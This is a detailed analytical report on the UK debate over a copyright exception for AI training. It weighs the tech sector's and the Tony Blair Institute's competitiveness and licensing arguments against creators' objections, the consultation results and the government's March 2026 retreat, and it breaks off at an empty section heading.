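# The tech sector's and the Tony Blair Institute's case for a UK copyright exception for AI training

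## What did the government propose, and who took which side?

Copyright lets the rights holder of a book, song, photograph or film control who may copy it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) copy enormous numbers of these works to train their models, often without asking. In December 2024 the UK government proposed making this lawful in Britain unless the rights holder objected. Text and data mining (TDM) is the legal term for copying works in bulk so that software can analyse them, and in this debate it includes training AI models. A TDM exception makes such copying lawful without permission.

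The trade body techUK, several AI developers and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the former prime minister's policy organisation, argued for an exception. Musicians, writers and most of the creative industries campaigned against one. In March 2026 the government stopped treating its proposal as the preferred option and has not chosen a replacement.

In this report, a creator is the person who made or performed a work, and a rights holder is whoever owns or controls its copyright, often a record label or publisher. Their interests overlap a good deal, but not completely.

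### Why training involves copying

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on very large amounts of data and adapted to many uses. Training one takes billions of items, such as web pages, books, pictures and computer code. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies where copying occurs in this process. First, someone assembles the material. Common Crawl, for instance, stores billions of web pages, while the LAION collections hold links to images along with their captions. The developer then downloads the works, copying them onto its own machines. Next, software removes duplicates and harmful material, breaks text into short units called tokens and turns those into numbers, or reduces pictures to their main features. This processing can create further copies, because UK law counts copies in any form and on any medium.

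During training, the model receives part of a text and predicts the missing or next word. Software then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve the next prediction. Google told the government that its models hold "learned relationships" and are not databases. Rights holders dispute this. The Publishers Association pointed to a model that had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. In a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. It remains disputed whether a finished model contains copies, but both sides accept that developers make copies while building one.

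The law that applies is that of the country where the copying happens, and the large AI firms told the government that they train their foundation models abroad, usually in the United States. UK law more directly affects firms that fine-tune models in Britain, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of data.

### What the law already permits

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work in the UK needs a licence (permission on agreed terms, usually for payment) unless an exception applies. Some developers have relied on two exceptions.

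Section 28A covers temporary copies, such as those a web browser keeps while it displays a page. The copy must be short-lived or a by-product, be essential to a technical process, and have no economic value of its own. Its only purpose must be to transmit the work in a network or enable a lawful use of it. Section 29A, which Parliament added in 2014, lets people run computational analysis on works they can lawfully access, but only for non-commercial research and if they acknowledge the source where practicable. A company building a commercial chatbot will struggle to fit its whole training process into either section.

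The Tony Blair Institute nonetheless says that how UK copyright law applies to training is contested, and argues that a "lack of clarity harms all stakeholders": creators go unpaid, rights holders cannot control how others use their works, and developers face legal hurdles. But the British Copyright Council, which represents rights holders and creators, told the government that the conditions in section 28A make it plain that the exception "is not a replacement for the licensing of restricted acts" in commercial crawling and storage. The Society of Authors blamed the consultation itself for creating uncertainty that harmed a licensing market that was just getting started.

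The Council has the stronger argument on the central case. A firm that downloads copyright works in Britain to train a commercial model needs licences, and TBI nearly concedes this when it writes that the proposed exception would "make it legal" to train on publicly available data for all purposes. The law is less certain in other cases. Lawyers can argue over whether a heavily compressed picture is still a copy, or whether a model trained abroad can infringe when it arrives in Britain, as in Getty Images v Stability AI. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that section 29A could cover some training but not the whole life of an AI system, and that this left researchers unsure at every stage. Commercial developers, though, seem to object mainly to how strict the law is. The UK Government places Britain among the countries with stronger protection for rights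 holders and less flexibility for developers.

### The four options

The consultation paper set three aims. Rights holders should be able to control and charge for the use of their work, developers should have easy and lawful access to large volumes of online material, and both should be able to see what went into a model. It then offered four ways forward:

- **Option 0:** leave the law as it is.
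- **Option 1:** strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- **Option 2:** create a broad TDM exception for any purpose, commercial training included, with no right to opt out.
- **Option 3:** create a TDM exception for any purpose from which rights holders may opt out, together with measures to make developers more open about their training data. This was the government's preference.

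An opt-out, or rights reservation, is a rights holder's statement that a work may not be used under the exception. For online works it would have to be machine-readable. The model for Option 3 was Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. Under either exception, developers would still need lawful access to a work, for instance through a subscription or because it is free to read online. Either exception would cover only the making of copies, so a service that gave the public a substantial part of a novel could still infringe copyright.

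Options 0 and 1 are closer than they sound, which affects how the consultation results should be read. UK law already requires licences for most of what developers do, so many supporters of Option 1 wanted the existing rules kept and better enforced, mainly by requiring developers to disclose what they had used.

### Who wanted what

techUK represents companies across the British technology sector. Walker and Verseckaite (2025), in *AI, creativity, and copyright*, gave its position the day after the consultation closed. They ranked Option 2 first, as the strongest competitive advantage for the UK's AI sector. Option 3 they called a big compromise which techUK could accept as "the very minimum needed to remain competitive", provided that developers could detect opt-outs automatically at the moment they collect data and that the law defined what counts as a reasonable effort to comply. They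 also opposed applying UK copyright rules to models trained abroad.

Not all developers agreed with techUK's ranking. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition, which represents early-stage British technology companies, wanted Option 2. Google supported a modified Option 3 with a separate exception for research. Adobe, whose customers are largely creative professionals, also leaned towards Option 3, though it acknowledged that developers would find Option 2 the most attractive. Several makers of foundation models opposed Option 3 altogether. They argued that if opting out were easy, so many rights holders would do it that the exception would achieve little.

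TBI called the government's proposal "a good starting point" and asked for four additions:

- The government should back international standards for opt-outs that go beyond robots.txt, the file on a website that tells automated visitors which pages they may read.
- Developers should disclose more about their training data, with some of the scrutiny by regulators taking place in private.
- There should be clearer standards on human creativity and on licensing, including standard contracts and a single, unrepeated exception under which the big rights holders could license material from the last 75 years to AI developers.
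- Public money should help the creative sector adapt, through a new Centre for AI and Creative Industries and a dedicated remuneration scheme.

So TBI was asking for more than techUK was, and some of it, the remuneration scheme especially, answers a complaint that creators had made.

On the other side, the British Copyright Council, UK Music, the Publishers Association, the Motion Picture Association, the News Media Association and the Creators' Rights Alliance supported Option 1. UK Music objected on principle that users must always obtain consent rather than assume it. International treaties allow copyright exceptions only if they are confined to special cases, do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder. The British Copyright Council argued that Options 2 and 3 fail all three parts of this test. The EU, Japan and Singapore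 are bound by similar treaty rules and have TDM exceptions, so their governments evidently disagree, but their view is not a ruling that the exceptions comply.

The Featured Artists Coalition (FAC) represents the performers whose names recordings are released under. It belongs to the Council of Music Makers, an alliance with the Ivors Academy (songwriters and composers), the Musicians' Union, the Music Managers Forum and the Music Producers Guild. These bodies represent the people who make music rather than the companies that often own the recordings. They opposed the opt-out exception alongside the labels, but the FAC also wants each artist's consent before anyone licenses their work for AI.

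Universities, libraries and life-science companies made up a quieter third group. Many wanted a narrower exception for research or for analytical uses, such as searching scientific papers, that would not help anyone generate rival songs or novels.

Some critics objected to TBI itself. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords who led the campaign there, objected that the institute takes money from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. Oracle sells computing capacity to AI developers, so Ellison's interest in the policy is fairly direct. The novelist Jonathan Coe objected to the backgrounds of the report's authors. TBI replied that it is independent of its donors. It also says that it consulted rights holders and creatives, and the report's opening chapter carries the name of a record producer, Fernando Garibay. None of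 this settles whether TBI is right, but its funding is a good reason to check its claims against evidence from other sources rather than dismiss them unchecked.

### What the 11,520 responses show

The government received 10,110 responses through its online form, Citizen Space, and 1,410 by email. It has published two sets of results, which the press has regularly confused. The earlier set, in the *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) from the government's science and culture departments (DSIT and DCMS), counts only the online responses. The later set, in the March 2026 report, adds the preferences that officials could identify in the emails.

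| Option | Online form only (December 2025) | Form and emails (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| 1: licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2: broad exception | 0.5% | no figure; the lowest of the four |
| 3: exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| No preference | 1.5% | no figure |

The 88% in many headlines is the share of online respondents who chose Option 1. CMU's *UK government must rule out new AI copyright exception* (2025), a music-business news report, explained this correctly, whereas Broadcast's *Almost nine in 10 respondents advocate for rights protections on tech* applied the figure to all 11,500 responses. The 95% that also circulated adds the 7% who chose Option 0, which is how the radio station LBC grouped the answers. Both figures are defensible if labelled correctly, and 95% is arguably the better measure of opposition to any new exception. The equivalent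 for all responses is 91%.

Assuming the online figures stayed the same, the two columns suggest that about three in ten email respondents chose Option 1 and about as many chose Option 0, though rounding makes these estimates imprecise. CMU suggests that most of the companies and trade bodies replied by email. If so, organisations were much less united behind Option 1 than individuals were, but hardly more supportive of the opt-out.

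More than 3,000 responses used template letters or answers circulated by campaigners, and officials counted each one separately. Even if every template response backed Option 1, just under three-quarters of the remaining responses would still back it, so the templates did not create the majority. The larger problem is that people chose whether to take part. DSIT and DCMS acknowledge that the result partly reflects how many individual creators replied, and most technology respondents favoured Option 2 or 3. The figures are good evidence of how strongly the creative sector feels, but not of what the wider public thinks or what an exception would do to the economy.

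### From proposal to retreat

In 2022 an earlier government announced a broad exception without an opt-out, then abandoned it after protests from the creative industries. The new consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. TBI published its report, *Rebooting Copyright*, on 2 April 2025, too late to be a consultation response but in time for the dispute in Parliament.

Members of the House of Lords tried to add copyright protections to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which had begun as legislation on other matters, and the government resisted. techUK objected to using the bill for copyright at all. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, the Commons and Lords sent the amendments back and forth until they reached a compromise. The resulting 2025 Act did not change copyright law, but it required ministers to publish an economic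 impact assessment and a full report by 18 March 2026.

On the day of the deadline, the UK Government announced that a broad exception with an opt-out "is no longer the government's preferred way forward", citing the strength of opposition, gaps in the evidence and the pace of change in AI and in other countries' law. It also declined to take Option 2 forward "at this time", and it did not adopt Option 1, which rights holders wanted. It decided against amending copyright law for models developed abroad and against intervening in the licensing market for now. Many had asked for a legal duty of disclosure, but the government offered work on best practice instead. It raised a narrower exception for science and research as a possibility but did not adopt it. In practice, Britain has Option 0 for now. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *A masterclass in can-kicking*, described the government as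 having no preferred option.

Little has changed since. In May 2026, a Lords committee that had held its own inquiry published the government's response (SCL, *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026). In August, the government answered Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for compulsory disclosure of training data, by pointing to a review of creators' control over their work that it had already promised in March.

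A reorganisation of government departments has made it less clear who is in charge. Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI with a seat at Cabinet, which World IP Review reported under the headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. A letter to Narayan, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), places the post in the Cabinet Office and the business department, outside the department responsible for the creative industries. On 13 October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. In the letter, published as the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the review of creators' control would appear and what the government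 was doing to support collective licensing for smaller creators. The committee asked for answers by 30 October, but Murray does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

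## Would an exception make the UK more competitive in AI?

The tech sector's main argument for an exception is that if Britain keeps or tightens its present copyright law, AI training will go to countries with looser rules, and investment, skilled people and new companies will follow. Developers can train a model almost anywhere, and copyright law is one factor in their choice. The United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union all give them more freedom than Britain does. The Tony Blair Institute adds that strict rules would cause friction with the US government.

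It is fairly clear that an exception would make the UK more competitive in AI, but not by how much. The very large sums that supporters quote depend on assumptions they rarely mention.

### How much copyright weighs with developers

The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic impact assessment that the 2025 Act required, reports no known training of frontier models, the most capable kind, in British data centres. Even Google DeepMind, based in London, has trained its frontier models abroad.

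Supporters of an exception disagree about how much copyright holds back British AI. Onward's *Permission to Learn*, a think-tank paper in favour of a broad exception, calls copyright "perhaps the gravest present danger" to British AI. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025 that copyright, computing capacity, energy prices, capital and skills were "of pretty equal relevance". TBI treats copyright as one obstacle among many, including a lack of computing capacity, high energy costs and a lack of talent, and accepts that an exception "on its own is not enough".

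TBI's view fits the evidence best. In a Tech Nation survey that the UK Government cites, around one in three British AI start-ups were considering relocating. Over 25% gave better funding or a larger market as the reason, while over 10% mentioned regulation, of which copyright is only a part. British companies' share of the world's notable AI models also fell, from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and zero in 2025. Tighter copyright law can't explain the fall, because the main change in those years, the 2014 research exception, loosened the law. Training came to need far more data, so the same law may have become a bigger obstacle, but training also came to need far more chips and electricity.

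The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include many of the largest AI developers, got a starker answer from a survey it commissioned of 500 people in British AI. Matthew Sinclair, who runs its UK office, reports the results in CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026). In the survey, 66% said projects would have to take place abroad if other countries protected text and data mining and Britain did not, though only 25% thought this would apply to "many" of them. Most respondents stood to gain from an exception and risked nothing by saying that a project might move.

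The case is stronger for small firms. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition told the Lords committee that university researchers can mine texts under the existing non-commercial exception, but lose that freedom when they set up a company to sell what they have built. Walker added that energy costs matter less for small models and for refinements of existing ones, which makes copyright a relatively bigger obstacle. A small British firm may also find it hard to move its training overseas, whereas a large American developer can train at home. Micro-businesses make up 70% of the AI companies the UK Government has identified in Britain. The case for small firms is probably the most convincing part of the competitiveness argument, though officials admit they need more evidence on fine-tuning and specialised models, which such firms tend to work on.

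### What other countries allow

Supporters are broadly right that the countries they cite are more permissive than the UK, but they tend to simplify. Onward writes that Japan has "no limits" on training with publicly available information, though Japan's exception excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. Singapore's exception is broader, and the UK Government used it as the model for Option 2 when assessing the likely effects.

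In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a flexible defence that courts apply case by case. *Crunch time for UK copyright*, a commentary from the think tank CEPA, reports that OpenAI asked Britain for something similar instead of an EU-style opt-out. But American law is not fully settled. In June 2025 a judge held that Anthropic could train on published books under fair use, but ruled against the company over its use of pirated copies. Thomson Reuters won a case against a direct competitor that had trained on its material. Walker counted about 20 significant lawsuits still running in December 2025.

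Other governments are also changing their minds. Australia ruled out an exception in 2025, but in October 2026 it was reportedly reconsidering one with an opt-out.

### The UK Day One estimates

techUK's best-known numbers come from UK Day One, a policy programme now published by a think tank, the Centre for British Progress. Walker and Verseckaite quote them as the effect on the British economy of two policies:

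| Period | Licensing-only regime | Broad exception |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −£29.9bn | +£22.16bn |
| 10 years | −£75.9bn | +£56.73bn |
| 20 years | −£182bn | +£131.61bn |

The £29.9bn figure comes from Julia Willemyns's *Copyright & AI: The Case for a Pro-Growth Approach* (2025). techUK attributes the loss to a regime that requires licences for everything, whereas Onward attributes it to the opt-out model. If Onward is right, the figure counts against the opt-out model, which techUK said it could accept as a compromise.

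Sinclair describes the method of a Centre for British Progress study from around January 2025, probably this one. The study compares the path of AI investment under the more restrictive laws of the UK and the EU with its path under fair use in the United States. It also "assumes removal of other capability constraints" that might limit investment. CCIA defends this assumption by arguing that the government was promising to remove those constraints anyway, so it made sense to ask how far copyright would still hold Britain back.

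That is a reasonable question, but the answer is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. techUK nevertheless wrote that Britain could lose "at least" £29.9bn. America also has more capital and a far larger home market, and in a comparison of investment paths, the effects of these advantages will be attributed to copyright unless the model separates them out.

When supporters argue that Britain is falling behind, they count the EU among the permissive places because it has an opt-out exception, yet in this comparison it is grouped with Britain among the restrictive ones. If investment has followed much the same path in the EU as in Britain, that suggests an EU-style exception does little to attract it.

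The estimate's baseline is also puzzling. Option 1 differs from current law mainly in its disclosure rules and its reach over models trained abroad, and it's hard to see how those differences alone could cost £182bn. The "loss" may be American-style growth that Britain would never have had, which would make the estimate a forecast about investment in general. Or it may be based on leading models leaving the British market, which would make it a forecast about Option 1's rules on imports. Neither would show what Britain loses by keeping its current law.

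Two other models give very different results. *Estimating the impact of a TDM exception* (2025), produced for CCIA by the consultancy Europe Economics, looked only at investment over a single year. It found that AI-related investment would be 17–38% lower without an exception. Sinclair told the Lords committee that this difference was worth about £1bn to £2bn a year. The estimate relies on the survey of interested parties, but the amount is at least believable.

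Public First, working for Microsoft, estimated that AI adoption would add £290bn to the economy by 2035 if all copyright content needed a licence, £220bn less than under a broad exception. That is hard to reconcile with the government's evidence, in which only around 1% of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that copyright risk was stopping or delaying their use of AI. CCIA itself argued in *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025) that an exception would mainly affect whether models are trained in Britain, with less effect on whether they are used here. A £220bn loss would seem to require British firms to lose access to foreign models.

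Publishers' bodies paid the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to review all three studies. According to the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026), the consultants found that none showed a net gain for the UK, because none counted losses in the creative and media sectors. Sinclair replied that the studies were never presented as full appraisals, and that the government could combine them with other evidence. He is right that a partial study can be useful, but nobody should quote its result as the effect on the whole economy, which is how techUK presents the UK Day One figures.

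Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2025) had reached a similar view before most of this modelling appeared. Ann Kristin Glenster, their report's lead author, said that "the business case has yet to be made for an opt-out regime". She was pointing to missing evidence, which doesn't show that an exception would fail. The later studies have supplied only some of that evidence.

### Models trained abroad

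Copying falls under the law of the country where it takes place, so a developer can train a model on British novels in an American data centre and then offer it to customers in Britain. TBI calls this a loophole and points out that stricter British law would not stop it.

Developers' ability to train models overseas weakens both sides' arguments. Rights holders gain little from rules that developers can avoid. But the present law also does not keep AI from British users, so an exception would mainly change where training happens. The benefits TBI itself describes are modest: British developers would depend less on training overseas, and firms that build on foreign models would have more legal certainty.

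Getty Images v Stability AI tested the loophole. Getty, a picture agency, sued the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim over the training because it lacked evidence that this had happened in Britain. The remaining question was whether Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the model available in the country. In November 2025 the High Court held that it had not, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Judges heard Getty's appeal in November 2026. If they side with Getty, some of what Option 1 would do about foreign models could happen without new legislation.

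TBI warns that applying British copyright rules to imported models could leave the country without the best tools. Onward adds that Britain accounts for less than 4% of the world economy, so developers could afford to skip it. Both have a point, but TBI goes too far when it says the EU's rules amount to "an import ban on most frontier-AI models". Meta did withhold a Llama model from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, but the UK Government notes that the EU's transparency requirements have not driven leading developers out. This is limited reassurance about Option 1, which could require licences for every copyright work used to train a model and would therefore cost developers much more than transparency requirements do.

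TBI says the US administration regards other countries' strict AI rules as anti-competitive, and that Britain could not easily enforce tough copyright law without straining relations with the US. This is a good reason to hesitate over Option 1, but a much weaker reason to create an exception, because Britain's current law already lets American companies train in America and sell in Britain.

In its March 2026 report, the Lords committee proposed a different way for Britain to compete, and TechRound quotes its hope that the UK could become a "world leading home for responsible, licensing based" AI. Walker had already given the committee techUK's objection that most big licensing deals are American because companies train there, and that Britain needs an exception to attract training before it can attract the deals. The committee's plan also depends on customers paying extra for a fully licensed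 model or on Britain restricting the alternatives, because customers can otherwise buy an unlicensed model trained abroad.

Beeban Kidron complains that an exception would make Britain an AI hub for Silicon Valley. The UK Government's figures provide some support for this. Firms with headquarters outside the UK earned 52% of the British AI sector's revenue in 2024, and officials expect most of the licensing savings under Option 2 to go to foreign companies. Foreign firms still employ people and invest in the UK, so the complaint doesn't show that Britain would be worse off overall. But growth in AI activity would overstate the benefit to British owners and creators.

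### The government's assessment

The UK Government put no money value on any of the four options, but promised a full assessment alongside any future legislation. What it offered was a judgement about the likely direction of each effect:

| Option | AI developers | Creative industries |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | Frontier training stays abroad; some smaller-scale development may suffer | Licensing keeps growing, though the most valuable deals may go only to large rights holders |
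| 1: licences in all cases | High compliance costs; some foreign models could arrive late or not at all | Licensing income may rise, unless developers pull out |
| 2: broad exception | Best of the four for AI growth, if other barriers also come down | Probably less licensing income and less reason to invest in new work |
| 3: exception with opt-out | Better than today but less attractive than Option 2; frontier training may still not come | Could go either way, depending on how many opt out and whether developers comply |

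Officials give the tech sector two of the things it wanted. They accept that copyright is "a significant constraint" on training competitive general-purpose models in Britain, and they rank Option 2 first for AI growth. They do not say that removing the constraint would be enough, or that Option 2 would be best for the economy as a whole.

The effect of Option 2 depends largely on whether other countries require licences for AI training. If developers can keep training abroad without them, Option 2 would mainly help firms already working in Britain and would do relatively little harm to rights holders. If foreign courts begin to insist on licences, a British exception would attract far more developers, but it would also do far more harm to rights holders by undercutting a licensing market that was growing elsewhere.

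Officials had some international evidence. One American study associated fair-use regimes with 5.25% higher research spending by technology and hardware firms, and CCIA has shown that AI investment is more intensive in countries with flexible copyright. The UK Government cautions that CCIA's comparison does not establish that flexible copyright causes the difference.

The large gains might come from wider use of AI. Drawing on OECD work, the government estimates these gains at £55bn to £140bn of extra output in 2030, so officials argue that even a small increase in adoption could be worth a lot. But they expect Option 2 to make little difference to the availability, quality or cost of most AI models in Britain if foundation models still come from abroad. Only a small and unknown part of the estimated gain depends on copyright.

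### Comparing the two sectors

Opponents of an exception often cite the size of the creative industries, which contributed £146bn to the economy in 2024, measured by gross value added (GVA), compared with about £12bn for AI. On those figures, putting the creative industries at risk for the sake of AI looks reckless.

However, the official definition of the creative industries includes software, IT and computer services, which account for £62bn of the total. A significant part of the AI sector falls inside that category, so some companies are counted on both sides of the comparison. Without software and IT, the creative total is £84bn, still seven times the AI figure. That £84bn includes £24bn from advertising and marketing, and another £24bn from film, television, radio and photography.

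Supporters of an exception also make an uneven comparison. Onward cites an estimate by Willemyns and Pedro Serôdio that only £8.3bn of the creative sector is plausibly at risk from AI training on the open web, against £106bn to £175bn that Britain could lose by 2035 if it missed out on AI's benefits. The first figure covers only the risk from one practice, while the second covers the benefits of AI in general, most of which Britain could still get from models trained elsewhere.

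Growth forecasts don't show whether an exception would make the UK more competitive either. The UK Government projects that AI could contribute £20bn to £90bn a year by 2030, assuming annual growth of 10% to 40%. That projection is for the sector under existing policy, and AI's contribution more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 without an exception. Creative output could be £60bn a year higher by 2035 if past trends continue, but that forecast leaves out the effects of AI. To choose between the options, ministers would need to know how much each one would change growth in both sectors. The government has commissioned research that it hopes will provide a way to measure this.

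## Can developers license what they train on, and do they owe payment?

Supporters of an exception believe that developers cannot buy all the permission they need, or should not have to. People often conflate these two claims. The practical claim is that too many people own too many works for a developer to reach a deal with all of them. The fairness claim is that a developer whose software learns from a page anyone can read owes the page's owner nothing, just as a human reader would owe nothing.

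Whether developers can license what they train on is a separate question from whether they owe payment. According to an opinion article in Times Higher Education, *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy*, India's government has rejected voluntary and collective licensing, partly because it thinks nobody could clear the rights at the scale AI training requires. But the government proposes a compulsory licence, which rights holders could not refuse, rather than letting developers train on the work for free.

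### Why licensing is expensive

Finding an owner, agreeing terms and making the payment all cost money, on top of the price of the licence itself. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) thinks these transaction costs are often prohibitive. One recording of a song can carry separate rights in the composition, the performance and the recording, and a film or television series can involve hundreds of rights holders, sometimes thousands. A developer can see from a web address where a file is, but not who owns the rights in it. For small rights holders on the web, TBI expects transaction costs to rule out training licences unless software can handle the licensing automatically.

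TBI also blames the terms that some rights holders insist on, which require a developer to say in advance exactly how, where and when it will use their work. Researchers often can't say, because they don't yet know what will be useful. TBI proposes standard contracts that leave the final use fairly open. These would cut costs, but rights holders have a good reason for asking about use. A publisher might be happy to license its journals for a search tool but not for a tool that writes substitutes, and an open-ended contract takes that choice away.

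Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former executive at Stability AI, now runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, learned from a LAION collection of 5 billion images (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). If every owner had accepted a penny an image, the bill would have been £50m, which a well-funded company could pay. But finding an owner, agreeing terms and sending the money would cost more than a penny, and these tasks would account for nearly all the expense.

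TBI also worries, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, that even with a workable payment system, only large AI companies could afford to pay. Book prices lend this some support. Newton-Rex said that HarperCollins had licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 each. Books3, a pirated collection that Meta, Apple and others used, held almost 200,000 books, so a lawful equivalent at that price would cost nearly $1bn. But small firms that pay for licences also lose out when their rivals don't, and Newton-Rex knows of investors who turned companies down for this reason. A licence also doesn't have to require a large sum up front. At Stability AI, Newton-Rex worked on a deal to license 800,000 songs for a share of revenue.

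Around the end of 2023, OpenAI said in evidence to an earlier Lords inquiry that it would be "impossible" to train the leading models of the day without copyright works. This is the best-known statement of the practical problem, but it is now dated because it came before most of the deals described below. It was also a claim about what models need to learn from, so a developer could accept it and still pay for the works.

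### What the deals prove

Newton-Rex counted at least 30 very large deals between AI companies and rights holders before 2025. The music site The Line of Best Fit reports in *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026) that WPI Economics had counted 274 commercial deals between AI developers and the creative industries by June 2026. These include agreements with Suno and Udio, which generate songs. The two counts measure different things, but together they are strong evidence that the two sides can agree terms. The UK Government accepts that the market is growing, to the benefit of both rights holders and developers, but it has too little public information about the deals to assess their effects fully.

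TBI's own report gives two examples of AI products built on licensed or carefully sourced data. Beatoven.ai has built a music generator entirely from licensed material, and KL3M is a "fairly trained" language model that handles administrative tasks with legal and financial data. KL3M has 3.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which makes it tiny compared with a leading chatbot. These examples show that a developer can build a useful specialised product this way, but not that it could build a competitive general-purpose model.

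Rights holders tend to claim more than this. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, which has over 70 members, calls the idea that licensing isn't feasible a myth in its *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (2025). In its *written evidence (AIC0001)* to the Lords committee, it called a dynamic licensing market "feasible and desirable" and cited Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement with authors, worth at least $3,000 a title. The settlement does put a price on books, and would cover about 500,000 of them at $3,000 each. But Anthropic was paying for its past use of pirated copies, and the judge had already accepted that it could train on published books under fair use. The settlement is therefore poor evidence of what a willing developer would pay for permission.

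The bigger problem is that most of the known deals are with companies that control large catalogues. A developer can license a million recordings from a record label in one negotiation, but might have to negotiate separately for each of a million personal websites. Newton-Rex told the committee that licensing is "a solved problem" and that AI companies lack the will to do it. He is probably right about large catalogues, but nobody has yet shown how licensing would work for the rest of the web.

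Collective licensing is the most plausible way to reach more people. A collecting society negotiates one licence for thousands of members and shares out the money. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025 that the CLA planned to launch a licence for AI training within a year. It would cover only text from people who opted in. The bodies behind it represent over 4,500 publishers and about 130,000 authors, so it could include many who would never get to negotiate with an AI company themselves. It would still leave out anyone who hadn't joined, including most people who have posted anything online.

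Pictures are harder to license. The Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which represents visual artists, had not joined the CLA scheme because the same image can appear on a book cover, in a gallery's photograph and on a dozen websites, and DACS can't work out what to charge without knowing where a developer found it. Artists' reluctance is less of an obstacle, since 84% of the 1,000 artists DACS surveyed said they would license their work if paid. But when DACS approached almost every company that makes image generators, many replied that they would wait to see what the government decided. That supports the rights holders' complaint that the consultation held back the market.

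DACS's head of policy, Reema Selhi, also distinguished between content deals and copyright licences, a difference that headline totals obscure. Under a content deal, such as Perplexity's with Getty Images, a developer pays for convenient access to good files and the information attached to them, whereas under a copyright licence it pays for permission to copy. No AI company wanted DACS's own bank of about 200,000 images, because, she said, they could probably get the pictures elsewhere for free.

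Under an exception, developers would still pay for private archives, live news feeds and well-labelled data. TBI notes that Google has signed licensing deals even though it could have trained in a more permissive country. But developers would have far less reason to pay for anything they could lawfully read online. An exception could leave the big content deals largely intact but eliminate the market that DACS and the CLA are trying to create for other rightsholders.

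So I think the practical claim is half right. Developers can license much more than they have, but not the whole open web, and the licensing-first approach that the Lords committee recommended would probably mean training on less of it. We can't tell from the existing deals whether developers could build a leading model with less.

The government has two modest plans for smaller sellers, neither of which would require developers to buy anything. According to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*, it will set up a working group to consider whether it can help independent creators license their work, and it intends to create a marketplace for digitised cultural material called the Creative Content Exchange. Newton-Rex dismissed the exchange as "a solution in search of a problem" because private marketplaces already exist.

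### Whose permission counts

When a label licenses a catalogue to an AI company, the singer may find out afterwards. The Featured Artists Coalition (FAC) finds this nearly as objectionable as a copyright exception. The FAC belongs to the Council of Music Makers, which set out its position in *Five fundamentals for music and AI*. The Council says each music-maker must give explicit consent before anyone uses their music to train a model, and neither a technology company nor a rights holder may infer that consent. It also wants music-makers to share fairly in the proceeds, including those from music that the trained model generates, and rights holders to disclose every AI deal and the works it covers.

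By June 2026 this dispute had become urgent. The FAC, the Ivors Academy and the Musicians' Union joined groups from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand in signing *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, an open letter organised by the European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA). Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) reported 31 signatories at the launch, and EMMA's copy now lists 37.

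The signatories say major labels and publishers have written to artists under existing contracts, telling them they will be opted in to AI uses by default, and that new contracts routinely contain AI clauses an artist must accept in order to sign. They want companies to end both practices, ask permission for each specific purpose, state how the artist, label and AI company will divide the money, and explain how an artist can later withdraw. The Line of Best Fit adds that when labels ask for consent, they often ask only about an artist's voice, not about feeding the music into a model. David Martin, the FAC's chief executive, told the site that artists must control "whether they even want to licence those rights in the first place".

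The labels see themselves as protecting artists. Warner Music, in a statement quoted by Music Week, said it was building a healthy AI ecosystem "on behalf of artists everywhere". The artists dispute its right to act on their behalf without asking them. The American Federation of Musicians has begun legal action against Warner and Universal over moves to settle lawsuits without compensating musicians.

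The FAC's demand goes too far as a statement of current law. Depending on the contract, a label that owns the copyright in a recording may be entitled to license it for training without the artist signing a new agreement. The signatories also rely on artists' image and personality rights, which British law barely recognises and which the Council itself asks the government to clarify and strengthen. The demand is much stronger as a call for fair treatment, because many artists signed their contracts before anyone had thought of generative AI and could not have negotiated a price for its use of their work.

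Supporters of individual consent should admit that it would raise transaction costs. The extra cost is small for a living artist whose label already sends royalty statements, but potentially very large for a 1968 recording with an orchestra on it. Defeating the exception would not be enough to meet the FAC's demand for individual consent, because under Option 1 developers would need a licence, but a label could still grant it without the artist's agreement.

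### The 75-year archive

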